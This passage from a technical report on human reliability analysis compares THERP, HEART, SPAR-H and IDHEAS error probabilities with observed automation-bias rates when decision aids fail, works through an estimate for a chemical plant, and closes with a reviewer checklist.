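This is close to THERP's 0.10, but the agreement means little because the HEART value depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Another analyst could reasonably decide that reviewers give the output little attention and choose type D, which gives 0.55. A third might consider the review complex and choose type C, which gives 0.99. Keeping type E but doubling both proportions gives 0.31. The analyst should therefore choose the type and proportions before looking at the observed rates. Otherwise, the analyst could choose them to match the estimate, and the comparison would not test it.

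### Methods that allow for misleading information

Some HRA methods give much higher values when a display or cue misleads the operator. The SPAR-H worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce have a multiplier of 50 for an interface that is missing or misleading. Applied to the nominal value for diagnosis, it gives

0.01 × 50 = 0.5

which is in the middle of the observed commission rates. Starting from the nominal value for action would give only 0.05, but judging an aid's advice counts as diagnosis.

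The cause-based decision trees, an HRA method from 1992, include a tree for cues that differ from what the procedure states. It asks what has prepared the operators for the difference:

| Preparation | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| The procedure warns that the cue may differ | 0.003 |
| Operators have practiced the specific situation | 0.01 |
| Operators have general training that should let them recognize the problem | 0.1 |
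| None of these | 1.0 |

The value of 1.0 reflects a belief that operators can't work out how a particular instrument will mislead them when nobody has warned them and they have other things to do. This is consistent with the behavior of the airline pilots, nearly all of whom shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

The lower entries are much harder to reconcile with experiments on aids. The AutoCAMS students were warned to check every diagnosis, but 43% of those in the first experiment still followed the wrong one. Among students who had practiced with silent failures, 18% missed the next one, which is 18 times the value for specific practice. The tree concerns cues and procedures, so these experiments don't test it directly, but they are a good reason not to claim 0.003 for a warning printed in a manual.

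### Observed rates beside the tabled values

The table shows the observed rates by setting. Commission and omission rates are for cases where the aid failed, and override rates are for cases where it was right.

| Setting | Commission | Omission | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 0.40 to nearly 1 | No direct rate | No direct rate |
| Students in flight simulations | 0.54–0.65 | 0.31–0.41 | No direct rate |
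| Clinicians | 0.37–0.90 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.30 for dermatologists, at least 0.02–0.81 for medication alerts |
| Students in process control | 0.20–0.74 | 0.80, or 0.18 after practice with silent failures | No direct rate |
| Experiments in human-computer interaction | 0.48–0.92 | No direct rate | About 0.18 across ten data sets |
| THERP, routine check | 0.10–0.20 | 0.10–0.20 | Not covered |
| HEART, type E with two conditions | 0.12 | 0.12 | Not covered |

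Most commission rates are four to eight times THERP's 0.10, and they fit its ranges better than its central values. A reviewer without a checklist falls under the 0.20 entry, whose range of 0.10 to 0.9 includes almost every rate in the table. An analyst who uses 0.10 without its range omits the part of the entry that best fits these rates.

### Why the rates differ

Some of the gap with HEART comes from different denominators. HEART's 0.02 counts failures among all performances of a task. If the task is "reach the right decision with the aid", most performances give the person no wrong advice to follow. If the aid is wrong once in 200 uses, a conditional rate of 0.3 becomes 0.0015 per use, which is lower than HEART's value for type F. Different denominators don't explain the gap with THERP, because its 0.10 is already a conditional rate: a checker can miss an error only if there is one.

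The difficulty of the cases matters more, and the unaided baselines show by how much:

| Study | Error without the aid | Error when the aid failed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka: events the aid did not announce | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Manzey and colleagues: first wrong diagnosis | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Layton and colleagues: poor route | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Küper and colleagues: skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004): unmarked cancers | 0.54 | 0.79 |

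People working alone on the flight, process-control and routing tasks erred no more often than THERP predicts for a checker. The evidence in these tasks was fairly plain, as THERP assumes. The error rate rose to about 0.4 only when a failing aid was present, so dependence on the aid explains most of the gap between that rate and THERP's value for these tasks.

Without any aid, the dermatologists and mammogram readers erred about five times as often as THERP's checker. Their task is almost entirely interpretation, which the table excludes, so 0.10 would be the wrong value for them even if the aid had no influence. Training radiologists to distrust the aid would address the smaller part of the problem.

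If an analyst treats the person's failure as highly dependent on the aid's, THERP's equation (1 + *P*) / 2 raises an error probability of 0.10 to 0.55. The weights in that equation have no documented technical basis.

### The case for the tables

Defenders of THERP can fairly object that students and paid volunteers produced many of the observed rates, while the handbook describes qualified staff with procedures and supervision. The handbook also gives starting values, which the analyst should adjust for stress, skill and dependence. Swain and Guttmann intended them for comparing designs and for rough comparisons between plants. An HEP of 0.10 is adequate for comparing two designs if it ranks them correctly, even if the true rate is 0.4.

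Some evidence also suggests that the tables work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared values from ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, with the results of operators' requalification exams. On average, the values differed from the observed failure rates by a factor of two, which is respectable for most risk models. They showed little or no bias for small HEPs but considerable bias for large ones, the range that includes automation-bias rates.

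HEART's multipliers have had a more extensive review. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and kept 180 that had usable error data, suitable participants and at least ten people per condition. They concluded that 32 of the 38 error-producing conditions needed no change, revised the other six and added two. The new conditions are distraction, with a maximum multiplier of 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the best hour (around 4 p.m.) and the worst (around 3 a.m.). If distraction had 30% of its full effect in the review example, the HEP would rise from 0.12 to 0.23.

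Bell and Williams also cite validation studies in which HEART's results broadly matched known data. Their review isn't independent, because Williams invented HEART and his company helped pay for the work, but the selection rules were strict and some of the revisions were substantial. For instance, it raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. The review supports the error-producing conditions better than the absolute probabilities, since Bell and Williams want further scrutiny of how error rates vary within each task type. Neither of the new conditions concerns reliance on an aid.

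The opposite criticism is that the tables overstate how reliably people check even each other's work. Watson and Sides (2018) argue in *Check Mate* that industries trust human checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. They reviewed the checks at a British nuclear site, where operating records linked a large share of human failures to checking. Two-person checks had become a habit, and staff assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake or hesitated to correct someone senior. If checks on colleagues can weaken in this way, 0.10 is hardly a cautious failure probability for checks on a machine that is nearly always right.

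In practice, analysts can resolve the dispute by following THERP's own advice. Bell and Swain tell them to use better data than the handbook's whenever they can find it, and an observed rate from a similar task in which the aid has failed is better data for this purpose. The tabled value is still useful as a sensitivity case and as a prompt to explain why the observed rate differs from it.

IDHEAS-DATA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer collection, makes that explanation easier because it links error rates to the conditions in which they occurred. Besides base rates and multipliers, it has a table on the combined effects of several factors, which an analyst can use to question whether HEART and SPAR-H are right to multiply factors together. Other tables cover dependence between tasks, recovery from errors, and how long tasks take, which affects Pt, the probability of running out of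 time. The table of situations in which a high percentage of people failed may be the most useful to a skeptical reviewer. If an HEP of 0.4 looks implausible, the reviewer can compare the conditions behind it with conditions that have produced similar failure rates elsewhere.

### A worked estimate

Suppose that a chemical plant has an aid that diagnoses faults, and that a demand is one real fault. In tests on 1,000 faults, the aid gave 994 correct diagnoses and 5 wrong ones, and was silent once. The plant has no measurements of how its operators respond when the aid fails, so the analyst needs three HEPs:

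- For commission errors, the two AutoCAMS experiments are the closest match. Together, 27 of 86 students followed their first wrong diagnosis, a rate of 0.31, which the analyst rounds to 0.3. The range is 0.1 to 0.75, from the lower limit of the second experiment to the highest rate in earlier work with the same simulation.
- For omission errors, Skitka's 0.41 becomes 0.61 after the adjustment for a first failure, rounded to 0.6. The range runs from the unadjusted 0.4 to the 0.8 that Bahner and colleagues found.
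- For override errors, the plant audits 300 correct diagnoses and finds that operators rejected 6 of them, a rate of 0.02 with an interval of 0.008 to 0.041.

| Error | Share of faults in which it can occur | HEP | Errors per fault | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.0002–0.008 |
| Omission | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.00004–0.004 |
| Override | 0.994 | 0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.008–0.041 |

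The ranges also allow for uncertainty about the aid's failure rates. Five wrong diagnoses in 1,000 tests are compatible with a true rate from 0.0019 to 0.011, and one silence with a rate from 0.0001 to 0.0047. Multiplying the lowest values together, and then the highest, makes the ranges too wide. Drawing repeatedly from both distributions, as was done for excess error, would narrow them.

Using THERP's 0.10 for the commission HEP would give 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005 errors per fault, a third of the estimate. If the plant's limit for this event were 0.001, the result would be within the limit with THERP's value but above it with the observed rate. Using HEART's value for task type H would give one error in ten million faults.

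At 50 faults a year, the plant should expect an operator to reject a correct diagnosis (an override error) about once a year, follow a wrong one (a commission error) about once in 13 years, and miss an unannounced fault (an omission error) about once in 33 years. Someone reading the incident reports from the first few years could easily conclude that distrust of the aid is the plant's only problem.

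An error's importance depends on its consequences as well as its frequency. An operator who rejects a correct diagnosis, for example, may still find the fault by hand. Suppose a chemical release follows 20% of commission errors, 50% of omission errors and 1% of override errors. These percentages are invented; a real analysis would take them from the rest of the risk model.

| Error | Releases per fault now | Releases per fault with an initial diagnosis |
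|---|---|---|
| Commission | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Omission | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Override | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |

The last column shows a proposal to make operators write down their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's. Assuming this lowers the commission HEP from 0.3 to 0.2, doubles the override rate to 0.04 and leaves omission errors unchanged, the proposal would prevent a third of commission errors but slightly increase the number of releases. The number of releases would not change if a release followed 0.5% of override errors instead of 1%. Before adopting the rule, the plant should therefore find out what its operators do after rejecting a correct diagnosis.

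The estimate includes no credit for a second operator because Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals. Applying THERP's factor of 0.5 would reduce the commission figure to 0.00075, which is still higher than the figure from THERP's 0.10 alone.

### A checklist for the reviewer

Someone judging an analysis of this kind can test it with these questions:

1. Does each event definition state what the aid did, what evidence contradicted it and how much time the person had?
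2. Do the commission and omission rates count only cases in which the aid had failed, and does the override rate count all the cases in which it was right?
3. Does the aid's failure rate enter the calculation exactly once?
4. Does the analysis give an unaided baseline from the same cases, so that a reader can tell difficult cases from the influence of the aid?
5. If the analyst used a THERP checking value, could the person see the aid's error directly, without interpreting anything?
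6. If the analyst used HEART, did they choose the task type before seeing the observed rates, and did they avoid type H for wrong or missing advice?
7. Did the participants in the source study already face the workload or time pressure for which the analyst applies a multiplier?
8. Does the rate describe a first failure after a long run of correct output? If it doesn't, how did the analyst adjust it?
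9. Does any reduction for training come from a test of the same kind of error, and how long after the training did that test take place?
10. Do staff perform the check as the procedure describes it? Watson and Sides give the example of a pair of operators checking that it is safe to move hazardous material, who depart from the intended method by having one of them check while the other watches.
11. Does the analysis include override errors and their consequences, especially if it recommends a measure that makes people more skeptical?
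12. Would the safety decision change at either end of the range? If it would, the organization needs to plant failures in the aid's output and count how many its own staff catch.
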